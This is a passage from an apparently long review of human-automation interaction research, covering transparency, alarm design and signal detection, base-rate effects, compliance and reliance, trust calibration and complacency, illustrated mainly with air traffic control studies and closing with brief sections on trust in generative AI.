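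*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested people's use of advice in more detail. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery, taking into account conditions such as rain on the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, it also showed how it had made its calculations and the predicted results for each vehicle. With this information, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. They had up to 25 seconds for each decision and no other tasks, conditions that an air traffic controller can't count on.

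The army aviators whom Vogl and colleagues tested in 2025 had more mixed results with their transparent display, which improved anticipation but not understanding.

### When more information fails to help

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, a program started up an entire simulated nuclear plant from cold while operators watched and stepped in when necessary. The transparent version of the program added separate screens that showed its current step, its past actions and any alerts. These screens made no difference to situation awareness, workload or whether the operators achieved their goals, but operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and did less checking.

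Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow the plant and the program at the same time, and that the new screens drew their attention away from the plant. That is plausible, but this experiment differed from the other two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which difference was responsible. A designer could still reasonably take the result as a reason to put the information where operators are already looking.

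Information also helps little if the operator can't act on it. In the six experiments where people only watched, they had no decision to improve, which may be partly why the results are so unclear.

Telling people how confident the automation was had no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment. For about half the students, the aid labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. These effects can cancel out, leaving people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. To use invented numbers, suppose an aid gives 60 less confident recommendations, of which 40 are right and 20 wrong. Without the label, people accept 36 of the right ones and reject 10 of the wrong ones, so they make 46 good decisions. With the label, they accept only 30 of the right ones but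 reject 16 of the wrong ones, which is still 46.

In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft while an automated aid advised them. Pilots who saw a graph of how the aid's confidence was changing followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of those who saw the graph rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

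Reasons can also make advice more persuasive than it should be. In two earlier experiments with the same kind of vehicle task, transparency improved decisions overall, but mostly because people accepted more of the correct advice. They did not get much better at rejecting wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people worse at rejecting it. People probably take the reasons as reassurance without checking them. They are more tempted to do this when the automation is usually right. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but not from one they knew to be highly reliable.

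Checking the reasons for an automated system's output won't help if the data behind them are wrong and the operator has no other source, as when the Patriot system misidentified what it was tracking. If the system uses neural networks, even its designers may not be able to say why it produced a particular output.

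## Alarms and when people obey them

Most alarms give the operator very little information, since they are either sounding or silent. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* stayed silent when it should have sounded. Air traffic controllers more often have the opposite problem, an alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong. Designers can reduce one of these errors quite easily, but doing so usually increases the other.

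### Thresholds and errors

An alarm turns a measurement that can take many values into a yes or a no. The conflict aid might give each pair of aircraft a danger score, based on how close they are likely to come, and sound whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Wind and radar errors make the prediction uncertain, so some safe pairs will score higher than some dangerous ones. Signal detection theory sorts the results into four kinds:

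| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm is silent | Miss | Correct silence (or "correct rejection") |

The hit rate is the proportion of dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of safe situations that do. Both depend on the alarm's sensitivity (d′), which is how well its scores separate danger from safety, and on its criterion, which is the threshold the designer sets.

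Suppose the scores of safe pairs follow a bell curve around 0, and those of dangerous pairs follow one around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2. Moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also gives more false alarms. To improve both rates at once, the designer needs better data or a better algorithm. If d′ were 3, a threshold of 1.5 would give a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of only 7%. Researchers can also work backwards from the two rates to find the sensitivity:

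d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. In the row with a threshold of 1.0, it gives 1 − (−1) = 2.

Designers of safety systems usually set the alarm threshold low, because failing to warn of a collision does far more harm than a needless warning. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should sound an alarm whenever the chance of a conflict exceeds about 1 in 1,000. But this calculation assumes every false alarm does the same small harm, so it leaves out the possibility that a hundred false alarms will change how the controller responds to the next real one.

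### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose there is danger in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an aid has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 checks, it will meet 100 dangers and sound for 99 of them. It will also sound for 999 of the 99,900 safe checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are therefore true, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

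P(danger | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

This is the alarm's positive predictive value, the probability that an alarm is true. In this example, raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change this value, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. The negative predictive value is the probability that silence is correct, and here silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 times.

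People find this calculation hard when they have to start from percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians worked out the predictive value correctly in 10% of cases when the problems stated probabilities, and in 46% when the problems gave counts of patients.

A controller who knows that nine alarms in ten are false may still have good reason to respond. Schuler sets out a rule, proposed by Jessie Yang, for operators who can check an alarm before acting on it. Slightly simplified, it says that checking is the best response when the positive predictive value is between these two limits:

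- Lower limit = cost of checking / cost of ignoring a real danger
- Upper limit = 1 − cost of checking / cost of acting on a false alarm

Suppose a check carries a penalty of 1, a needless turn 4 and an ignored conflict 1,000. The controller should then check when between 0.1% and 75% of alarms are true, and act without checking when more than 75% are. An alarm that is right 9% of the time is therefore well worth checking. However, the rule holds only if checking reveals whether the alarm is true, and the penalty for checking is higher when the controller is busy.

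### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes between two ways of depending on an alarm, both of which, unlike trust, are behaviours. Compliance is acting as if there is danger when the alarm sounds, for instance by turning an aircraft. Reliance is acting as if there is no danger while the alarm is silent, for instance by getting on with other work.

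If people respond logically, compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence is correct, so false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. An operator who has heard many false alarms would hesitate at the next alarm, but would have no reason to watch the instruments between alarms.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found partial support for this with pilots who flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). A high rate of false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. Each pilot saw the aid make only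 a few errors, so the statistical evidence was weak.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore exposed people to many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. The researchers told these last two groups which kind of error to expect.

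| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Average response time to a real failure after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since people with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as people with the perfect one. But they relied much less on its silence, and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms did reduce compliance, as expected. People whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to real failures, longer than the group without an aid, which took 0.91 seconds.

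The researchers scored tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Surprisingly, users of the aid prone to false alarms did worst, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for users of the aid prone to misses and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. That aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their poor tracking suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway.

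Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole aid is unreliable. Another possible explanation is that this aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials (90%), so participants could expect an alarm almost every time and may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for it. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because these participants responded slowly, but someone who looked early could still be slow if they double-checked after the alarm. An aid that sounds this often is also a poor model of one that sounds twice a day.

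Later results are mixed. In 2009, Stephen Rice found that each kind of error had a large effect on the behaviour it should affect and a smaller effect on the other. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared aids for detecting air traffic conflicts. Student pilots did better at both detecting conflicts and a tracking task when false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one than when the two were equally common.

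In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, people were more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. Unchecked compliance fell by roughly 25% when the proportion of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%, but unchecked reliance fell by the same amount when the proportion of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. False alarms are therefore not always worse than misses. However, people can respond to misses only if they find out about them. Dixon's students saw after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a controller may never learn that the aid missed two aircraft that happened to pass safely.

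### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 how reliable an aid must be to help at all. They collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, and scored each from −2 (the aid clearly hurt performance) to 2 (it clearly helped). A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. They concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable is likely to be worse than none. People often keep depending on a bad aid, even though they could in principle ignore it and do no worse than without it.

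Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the scores. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the FAA with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They dropped several of the original studies, mostly for lacking a proper comparison with unaided work, and measured the size of each effect instead of whether it was statistically significant. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

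The interval is so wide because the individual results vary greatly. In one study, a 67% reliable aid greatly improved the performance of participants whose only task was an artificial visual search. In another, an 80% reliable aid slightly worsened the performance of people flying a simulated drone. All the negative results in Rein and colleagues' analysis came from two studies by a single research group, including the experiment with 72 alarms in 80 trials. Without those two studies, the data would contain no crossover point.

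Only one of the 12 studies tested certified air traffic controllers. Novices have more to gain from a mediocre aid than experts do. Rein and colleagues point out that experts already perform well without help, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might harm their work.

A more basic problem is that reliability depends on which silences count as correct decisions. Rein and colleagues examined a tool used by American controllers to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers had tested it on pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The best version was 96% reliable when every correct silence counted. But many of those pairs would not have worried a controller, and the figure was 19% when no silences counted. The same tool could therefore be far above or far below the cut-off.

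Overall reliability is also a poor measure of an alarm for rare dangers. The detector in the base-rate example is right in 99% of checks, although 91% of its alarms are false. An alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of checks. The 70% estimate is best treated as a warning that poor aids can do harm. A designer who needs a minimum standard should test the aid with the people who will use it.

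### Crying wolf at work

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, after hearing many false ones. In hospitals, people more often speak of alarm fatigue, which means becoming less responsive after too many alarms of any kind. Some of those alarms are accurate but need no action, such as one that sounds when a patient turns over in bed and his heart rate briefly crosses a limit. Researchers use the term "nuisance alarms" for alarms that are no use to the operator.

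Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, studied how long alerts lasted and whether and when air traffic controllers responded. They estimated that in the American centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

False alerts don't seem to have made air traffic controllers ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 real-world conflict alerts at five facilities, 47% of which were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

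This is better evidence about working controllers than any student experiment, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. More than half of the alerts were true, so the study can't show what happens when nearly all are false. If a controller had turned the aircraft before the alert, the response shows good anticipation rather than compliance.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the 315 alerts (99.4%) to be false. The two true alerts were too few to calculate a meaningful response rate. Controllers also had other accurate tools that helped them anticipate conflicts. According to the paper, false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard other warnings that use the same sound.

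Experiments by Manzey and colleagues in 2014 may explain why the effect is stronger in some places than in others. They simulated the control room of a chemical plant. Participants ignored many alarms from a system that was often wrong when they couldn't check whether the alarms were true. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert by looking at the radar screen, which is usually in front of them, but a nurse who is busy with one patient may have to leave the room to check on another.

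### Reducing the harm from false alarms

The most direct remedy is to make the detector better at telling real hazards from harmless events. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, recommended changing both the algorithms behind controllers' alerts and the way the alerts appear. The engineers who tested the conflict-prediction tool used better algorithms and settings to cut its false alarms from about nine for every true alarm to about four, with almost no change in the hit rate. Raising the threshold alone would have lowered the hit rate.

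Designers can also tell operators how often alarms are true. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, people told this made more appropriate use of an aid for identifying enemy soldiers. In Schuler's research, people told an aid's accuracy adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. Which figure designers give may matter, since Bagheri and Jamieson found no improvement in 2004 when they told people an aid's hit rate. An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, which can't be worked out from the hit rate alone.

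Graded alarms give this information each time they sound. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed them in 1988 under the name "likelihood alarm displays". The American conflict-prediction tool does something similar by showing a red number if aircraft are likely to come too close to each other, and a yellow one if only the buffer zones around them are likely to do so.

The detector in the base-rate example could use a second, higher threshold to separate urgent alarms from milder ones. If its scores follow bell curves, a higher threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still catch about 91% of dangers. In 100,000 checks, the urgent alarm would sound about 141 times and be true 91 times, or 65% of the time. The milder alarm would sound another 957 times, and only 8 of those alarms would be true. The controller could respond to the urgent alarm immediately and check the milder one when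 there was time.

Grading the alarms doesn't make the detector more sensitive, and people may learn to ignore the milder alarm altogether, as some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots rejected all low-confidence advice about ice. In this example, they would then miss 8 dangers that a single alarm would have announced in the same tone as the other 91. Whether graded alarms help therefore depends partly on whether operators have time to check the mild ones.

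## Trust and the decision to use automation

Trust is an attitude and dependence is a behaviour, so an air traffic controller can depend on a conflict aid without trusting it. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, meaning how well it can do what the operator needs, so a controller can also trust an aid that is not trustworthy.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place it in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an air traffic controller believes that the aid caught every conflict last month, so trusts it and intends to switch it on when traffic builds up. But if switching it on takes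 six keystrokes and three pilots are calling, the controller may carry on by hand.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide how far to trust automation:

- Performance is what the automation does, such as how many of last month's conflicts the aid caught.
- Process is how it works. A controller who knows that the aid extends tracks in straight lines can expect it to do worse when aircraft are turning.
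- Purpose is why the designers built it. An aid meant for cruising aircraft may be unsuitable for aircraft queueing to land.

Trust in an automated aid tends to be fragile when it rests on only one basis, such as the aid's past performance. An air traffic controller who knows only that record can't explain the aid's first mistake, but one who also knows how the aid works may understand why it gave a needless warning about an aircraft that was about to turn, and trust it as much as before.

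Bonnie Muir predicted in 1987 that trust in machines would develop as it does between people, based first on predictability and last on faith. When she and Neville Moray tested this in 1996, faith came first. Lee and See explain that new operators have often read what a machine is for but have not yet seen it work. A later repetition of the experiment with students found neither order, and dependability predicted trust best throughout. The order probably depends on what people learn about the machine and when.

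Trust is calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. Excessive trust is called overtrust, and insufficient trust is called distrust. Trust that matches the automation's average reliability can still be wrong in each situation. For example, an aid's warnings to an air traffic controller might be correct 98% of the time when both aircraft are flying level and 50% of the time when one is climbing. If three-quarters of the warnings concern level flight, 86% are correct overall. A controller who expects any warning to have an 86% chance of being correct trusts the aid slightly too little in level flight and far too much when an aircraft is climbing.

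This controller's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust is specific when people trust different functions of a system to different degrees and adjust their trust as conditions change. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that large differences in a system's capability produce large differences in trust.

Calibration is hard to measure because someone who rates their trust at 70 out of 100 doesn't necessarily expect the machine to be right 70% of the time. Researchers can test with more confidence whether trust rises and falls with reliability. Calibrated trust also isn't enough to decide what the operator should do, since an alarm that is usually false can still be worth checking.

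### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, introduced four terms for what people do with automation:

- **Use** is choosing to switch automation on or off. A pilot might engage the autopilot for a long cruise and disengage it to land.
- **Misuse** is depending on automation too much, as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did when they took their position from the GPS unit and ignored the lookouts.
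- **Disuse** is neglecting automation or using it too little. Lee and See's example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms.
- **Abuse** is automating a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance. Designers and managers do this, not operators. An example would be installing an aid that gives controllers too little time to decide whether to veto a turn.

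Abuse can cause misuse and disuse. Some controllers with such an aid would probably let every turn through, and others would switch the aid off. An investigator who knew only the terms "misuse" and "disuse" would blame the controllers in both cases.

Investigators can easily apply these terms unfairly after an accident. An operator who always follows advice that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes follow bad advice, and the bad result doesn't show that following it was a mistake. To call it misuse, an investigator has to show that more checking would have been worth the time, given what the operator could have known.

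### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an early experiment that lasted 60 trials over three days, including 10 for training. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked, then fell sharply when it failed to respond accurately on trial 26, and again on trial 40.

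Trust took several trials to recover. Lee and Moray modelled this by making trust depend on its own previous value, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. A simplified version is:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 when a fault occurs and 0 otherwise, and a is between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.7 and a single fault lowers trust by 3 points. Trust is then 2.1 points below its usual level after one more trial, 1.5 after two and 0.5 after five.

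The equation predicts that trust will eventually recover completely, but in the experiment it didn't. Lee and See suggest this was because people who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller working. How much of a problem this is depends on what is automated. An air traffic controller can ignore the conflict aid's warnings and still notice that they are usually correct, but can't find out whether the aid would transmit good turns without letting it do so. Small differences in trust can therefore grow. Someone who trusts the machine just enough to switch it on sees it succeed and comes to trust it more, while someone slightly more doubtful leaves it off and never sees whether it works.

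The participants' trust was fairly specific. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Trust alone did not predict when people would use the automation. Participants also rated their confidence in their own manual control, and they tended to leave a task to the machine when their trust was higher than their self-confidence:

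tendency to use automation = trust − self-confidence + personal bias

Suppose two operators both rate their trust at 6, but one rates their self-confidence at 4 and the other at 8. Leaving out personal bias, the less confident operator uses the automation (6 − 4 = 2) and the more confident one doesn't (6 − 8 = −2). If a fault then lowers both operators' trust to 3, only the less confident operator switches to manual control.

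Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. Trust accounts for only part of this very good fit. The model also includes each person's bias for or against automation, and people tend to keep doing what they did on the previous trial.

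People sometimes misjudge their own ability. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that participants switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

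### Why trust ratings predict dependence only weakly

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between trust and dependence from published experiments. The average was only 0.15, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from just six people, too few for it to be statistically significant. Three of the negative correlations came from Lee and Moray's work.

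The link between trust ratings and dependence may be weak partly for statistical reasons. Two people who trust a machine equally may rate their trust 7 and 5 out of 10, and when everyone in an experiment works with the same machine, their trust may not differ much. Patton also found that trust and dependence generally rose together when experimenters made automation more reliable. Trust ratings could therefore help a designer compare two versions of the conflict aid, but not identify which controller will stop checking.

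People can also have good reasons to depend on automation more or less than they trust it. Wickens points out in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that people will do a task themselves if they enjoy it, even when they trust the automation. A driver who likes mountain roads, for example, may leave cruise control off. People also use automation they distrust when they have too much else to do, or when a supervisor or company policy requires it.

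Patton describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people trusted the automation less as their workload increased, but also spent less time looking at the task it was doing. Anyone judging their trust by their eye movements would have wrongly concluded that it had risen. In Patton's own experiments, the difference between trust and self-confidence predicted the use of automation, as it had in the pasteurisation plant, but so did how hard people found the task.

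Trust may predict checking somewhat better than it predicts use. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but this figure comes from only two studies, one with six participants. Vogl and colleagues found a different pattern in army aviators, whose checking changed without a significant change in their reported trust.

### Three sources of variation

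Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review divides trust into three kinds by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age and culture, among other factors. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the risks, the workload and the person's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system.

A trusting disposition does not make someone gullible. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about their general attitude to automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs further investigation.

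How much trust people lose after a failure can depend on the situation. When a navigation aid made mistakes, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers who knew the city were more confident of finding their own way.

Yang and colleagues studied learned trust by giving 75 people a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then saw 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen before. For each pair, they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

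The aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. If one failure cancels out six successes, for example, trust will grow only if the aid is right more than six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. Trust also fell further after bad advice if the person's final answer was wrong, and rose more after good advice if the person's own first answer had been wrong. Two people with equally reliable aids could therefore come to trust them differently if one has a better memory and so benefits less from the advice.

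### Repairing trust

After a failure, automation can regain some trust by working well, as it did in the pasteurisation plant. But first impressions tend to last, so automation that starts out unreliable and then improves gets less trust than its later performance deserves.

Lee and See report that trust falls during a lasting fault until operators understand it and find a way to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large one whose effects are always the same. If the conflict aid always places aircraft 200 feet too high, a controller who knows this can allow for it.

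Explanations can restore trust in automation, but they can also lead people to trust it too much. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might go wrong. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their dependence on it, even when the aid did not deserve it. False reassurance can also offset the effect of errors. In a 1995 experiment, people normally responded to warnings more slowly after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this.

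Machines can apologise, deny responsibility, explain their mistakes or promise to do better. Esterwood and Robert tested all four strategies in 2023 with 400 people who worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes, and none of them fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This may be a good thing, because people should trust a robot less if it keeps making the same mistake. An apology that raises trust without any change in the robot makes people's trust match its reliability less well. The better test of a trust repair is therefore whether people then accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice.

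### Whether trust is one thing

Some researchers doubt that trust explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that human factors relies too much on "folk models", everyday labels that name a problem without showing how it comes about. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that trust, like situation awareness and mental workload, is supported by many experiments and can be measured separately from performance.

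The critics are right that trust is commonly used in circular explanations. For example, an investigator might say that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did not check the GPS unit because they trusted it, when the only evidence of their trust is that they did not check. Asking people about their trust avoids this circularity, but their answers predict their behaviour poorly. The defenders' best reply is the pasteurisation plant study, in which researchers followed the same people over many trials and used self-confidence as well as trust to predict their behaviour.

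Researchers who study trust may also be measuring different things. Patton cites a 2021 review that found more than 30 measures of trust, including questionnaires, heart rate and behaviour. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two trust questionnaires measure different things. Two experiments that use different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about trust and both be correct.

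Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, is less troubled by this. She considers Lee and See's definition of trust robust and thinks the disagreement is about how to measure it, which will always depend on the context. This is reasonable as long as researchers state which measure they used and which behaviour they expect it to predict. Using the word "trust" for several processes does the most harm when someone averages results from studies that measured different ones.

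### Trust in AI systems

Chiou thinks the older concept of trust suits an operator deciding whether to accept a signal, but is not enough for more capable and interactive systems. Chiou and Lee (2023) also argue in *Trusting Automation* that research has focused too narrowly on calibration. Chiou would pay more attention to how the decisions of people and machines depend on each other, and to whether their values agree.

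The balance between trust and self-confidence seems to matter with AI. Hao-Ping Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than a record of who switched to manual control.

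However, people's self-confidence may depend partly on the machine. Li, Yang and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and that this could continue after they stopped working with the AI. Telling people immediately whether their decisions were correct reduced this effect. The difference between trust and self-confidence is less informative if the machine is changing both.

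Trust may also be harder to calibrate when a system explains itself fluently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty narrowed the gap between judged and actual accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, but people could still trust longer explanations more.

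People who worked in Lee and Moray's plant could see a pump fail and learn how far to trust it, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out that the advice was wrong. The chatbot's code at least fails visibly when it doesn't run, but a user who has learned exactly how far to trust that code has learned little about how far to trust the legal advice.

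## Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking automation less closely than its known failure rate and the stakes warrant. An air traffic controller may be complacent if they stop searching the screen because the aid that warns of conflicts between aircraft has given no warnings all morning. Automation bias is using an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. A controller shows this bias if they accept the aid's advice to turn an aircraft left without checking what is to its left.

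Complacency and automation bias overlap here because both controllers failed to look. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, argue that following advice without verifying it corresponds directly to monitoring a machine too little. If the controller does look, sees another aircraft to the left and accepts the advice anyway, that is automation bias without complacency. Both can be forms of misuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense of depending on automation too much.

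### Testing for complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence. Forty people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand in four 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the dials. For some people, the automation caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout, and for others it caught 9 of every 16. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four in five for people whose automation varied.

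Some people in the constant-reliability groups had automation that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, so a good record can't fully explain complacency. Constancy seems to matter too. Someone whose automation keeps changing in reliability has a reason to keep checking how good it is.

The problem disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which is better explained by competition for attention than by boredom. If boredom caused complacency, monitoring should have been worst among people who had nothing else to do. The steering target drifts within seconds and the fuel tanks drain within minutes, while the dials usually require no action. Glancing at the dials therefore takes time from a task that certainly needs it, to guard against a failure that probably hasn't happened. When monitoring is the only task, a glance takes no time from anything else.

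### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, and a failure can begin and end while the operator is looking elsewhere. Aerossurance's *Complacency* also quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a poorly designed system.

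A simple model shows how many failures a sensible operator might miss. Suppose a failure is visible for w seconds and the operator, who is busy with other tasks, checks at random moments, on average r times a second. The chance that no check falls within those w seconds is e^(−rw). If each check costs c in neglected work, failures occur f times a second and each missed failure costs L, the total cost per second is:

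cost = r·c + f·L·e^(−rw)

More checking raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the proportion of failures missed is:

e^(−rw) = c / (f·w·L)

Suppose the automation lets through two malfunctions every ten minutes, each visible for 10 seconds, and missing one does as much harm as 50 checks. The operator should then check about every 20 seconds and will miss 60% of the failures. If a miss is as bad as 500 checks, the operator should check about every 4 seconds and will miss 6%. If it is only as bad as 20 checks, the operator shouldn't check at all. (An operator who could look exactly every ten seconds would catch everything, but the other tasks rarely allow such regularity.)

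A detection rate of one third could therefore be negligent or sensible, depending on consequences that most experiments leave vague. But I don't think this invalidates the 1993 result.

The groups with constant and variable reliability faced about the same number of failures on average, so if one group was checking the right amount, the other probably wasn't. Both could have been right if changing reliability itself made extra checks worthwhile, which is possible.

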